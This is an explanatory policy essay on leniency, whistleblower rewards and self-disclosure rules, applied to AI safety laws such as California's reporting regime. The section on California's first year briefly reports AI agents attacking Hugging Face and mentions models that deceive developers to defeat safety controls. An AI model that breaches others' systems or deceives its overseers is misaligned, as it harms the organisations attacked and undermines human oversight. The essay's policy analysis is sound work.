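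The Commerce Department usually cuts the starting penalty for an export violation by about half if the violator voluntarily discloses it. Since 2023 it has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason to raise the penalty. The German software company SAP disclosed that it had exported software to Iran thousands of times. In 2021 it paid about $8 million and avoided prosecution, after spending more than $27 million to improve its controls.

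The department also receives many reports of trivial faults. In 2022 it created a faster procedure for minor violations so that investigators could concentrate on serious ones. The number of disclosures cannot show how many violations companies did not report. The discount is more likely to attract a seller that has made a mistake than an intermediary whose whole business is smuggling chips.

### Paying employees to report

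Employees often know about a violation long before the authority does, but reporting it can end their careers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their job significantly changed.

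Money appears to encourage people to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. The law is especially relevant to health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. However, health-care companies differ from others in many ways, and the study could include only frauds that somebody had exposed.

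The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. It received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Awards can therefore attract many tips without giving an agency much useful information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would offer similar payments for information about chip smuggling.

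An award based on the fine would be small under some AI laws. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000 per violation. A senior engineer's stock in a leading AI company may be worth far more than that, and a scandal could reduce its value.

### What AI laws offer

California's law prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to National Law Review. It mainly protects employees whose work involves the most serious risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may not qualify. Regulatory Oversight (2025) reports that a whistleblower who sues can obtain only a court order and legal fees, so a dismissed employee might win and still receive no compensation under this law.

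The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would offer more protection. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, along with damages and double back pay. The Act would cover reports about security weaknesses and dangers to the public as well as breaches of the law. Like California's law, it would offer no award for reporting.

Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a state website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. California also exempts incident reports and employees' reports from its public records law. These protections make reporting less risky, but they also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the system works.

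The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a developer amend its first report when it learns more, so the developer has less reason to wait until an investigation is complete. Developers can send their 24-hour warnings about imminent danger to the police or another suitable authority. The law also encourages them to report incidents involving less advanced models, but offers no reward for doing so.

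Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act sets a lower penalty for companies that report their own violations. The EU AI Act comes closer, because national authorities must consider whether a company reported its own breach when they set fines for most types of breach. The separate article on fines for general-purpose models does not include this requirement. The Act also gives companies a grace period, until 2 August 2027, to comply for general-purpose models they put on the market before August 2025, but this does not cover violations of other laws.

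A RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), draws on seven American systems of security regulation, including those for nuclear plants and chemical facilities. Its most demanding option combines incident reporting, whistleblower protection and inspections with corrective action plans and penalties that rise in stages. A company could then fix a problem before facing the heaviest penalty. But the option also includes public disclosure of non-compliance, which could discourage companies from admitting problems.

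### California's first year

California's reporting duties took effect in January 2026, and their first major test came that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a senior official at the state's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which generally means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to defeat safety controls can also trigger a report, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed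 to provoke it and significantly increases catastrophic risk.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", but the definition leaves out many high-risk events that end without injury. Aviation regulators, by contrast, want to hear about near misses before somebody dies.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards the gap as a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That August, OpenAI asked for a stronger law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's role in the attack was already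 public, so it had less to lose by supporting the change than it would have had before.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November study of the law's first year, concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November the state proposed further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

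The emergency services office is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027. Even then, a low number of reports could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the definition, or that companies failed to report them.

### A model that turns out to need a licence

Suppose a company already uses a model internally, and a new test shows that the model is capable enough to need a licence, which the company does not have. The model is worth $200 million in future business. If the authority discovers the violation, it will fine the company $150 million and order it to delete the model. The company thinks there is a 20% chance of discovery, mainly because an employee might talk.

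If the company stays silent, it expects to lose 20% of $350 million, or $70 million. Deleting the model would cost it $200 million for certain. The cost of reporting depends on the rule:

- Under strict penalties, the company pays the full fine and loses the model, at a cost of $350 million.
- With a 90% discount on the fine but no way to license the model, reporting costs $215 million.
- With the same discount and a right to apply for a licence, it costs $75 million. This includes $15 million for the fine, $20 million for the application and $40 million for a 20% risk of refusal.
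- Under an amnesty with a right to apply, there is no fine, so reporting costs $60 million.

In the last two cases, the company can keep using the model under supervision while the authority decides.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice at a 20% chance of discovery | Cheaper choice at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict penalties | $350 million | Silence | Silence |
| 90% discount, no licence possible | $215 million | Silence | Silence |
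| 90% discount, licence possible | $75 million | Silence | Reporting |
| Amnesty, licence possible | $60 million | Reporting | Reporting |

The discount and the chance to keep the model each save the company a similar amount, but neither alone makes reporting cheaper than silence. With a right to apply for a licence but no discount, reporting would still cost $210 million. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of discovery to 30%, silence would cost $105 million, and the 90% discount would make reporting cheaper as long as the company could also apply for a licence.

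The numbers are illustrative, but they also show a weakness in the amnesty. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the company reports only if it thinks the risk of refusal is below 25%. If the chance of discovery is 30%, that limit on the risk of refusal rises to 42.5%. In both cases, the owner of a model that is almost certain to be refused stays silent, and that model may be the most dangerous. Unless the authority pays for models it refuses, it has to find such a model itself.

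### Designing an amnesty

A single amnesty when the law takes effect would not help this company if it ran its test a year later. Congress gave gun owners a fixed 30 days in 1968, but they usually knew what they had. An AI law could instead count the days from the developer's discovery, as the EPA does with its 21-day limit. The company might then lie about the date, so it should have to keep dated test records that inspectors can check.

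The amnesty also has to protect both the company and its staff. Otherwise, an executive who faces prison or a board whose company is unprotected may block the report. The Justice Department's leniency programme deals with this by covering cooperating executives along with the company.

Protection from one authority may not be enough if others can still sue. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that disclosing an illegal discharge to the EPA could help private citizens sue the company, while disclosing late paperwork generally could not. This may be another reason companies mostly reported paperwork violations. An AI developer could face a similar risk under the FRONTIER Act, because state attorneys general can receive incident reports and bring their own cases.

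Most existing schemes exclude some violators. An AI amnesty could refuse companies that know they are under investigation, have caused serious harm or have used the amnesty before. Each exclusion preserves deterrence but leaves the excluded companies with a reason to hide. A developer whose model has helped someone commit a crime may have the most urgent information to give, so the law could still offer it a smaller reduction in penalty.

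### Can companies buy forgiveness?

Leniency makes breaking the rule cheaper for anyone who expects to claim it. In the example, a company that plans to break the rule expects to lose $70 million without an amnesty and $60 million with one. A large developer might train a model without permission, profit from it and then confess when a competitor catches up, treating the reduced penalty as a late licence fee.

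Kaplow and Shavell answer that the authority can set the reduced penalty close to what a silent violator expects to pay, so that deterrence barely changes. Combining leniency with better detection can even strengthen deterrence. With a 30% chance of discovery and the 90% discount, the company's cheapest option costs $75 million, more than the $70 million it originally expected to lose.

The authority can also waive the punishment but take back what the company earned from the violation, as the EPA does. This makes it harder to profit from deliberately breaking the rule, but it weakens the incentive to report a valuable model. As a compromise, the authority could take back past profits and let the company earn future ones under a licence.

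Companies can abuse leniency in subtler ways. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) uses a theoretical model to show that companies might form "sacrificial cartels" in less valuable products, then confess to them to make convictions over their more valuable products less likely. An AI developer could similarly report a minor breach involving an old model to look cooperative while hiding its best model.

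The authority can limit this by giving a company credit only for the violation it reports. A developer that confesses to late paperwork would escape the fine for it, but inspectors would visit its data centre as often as before.
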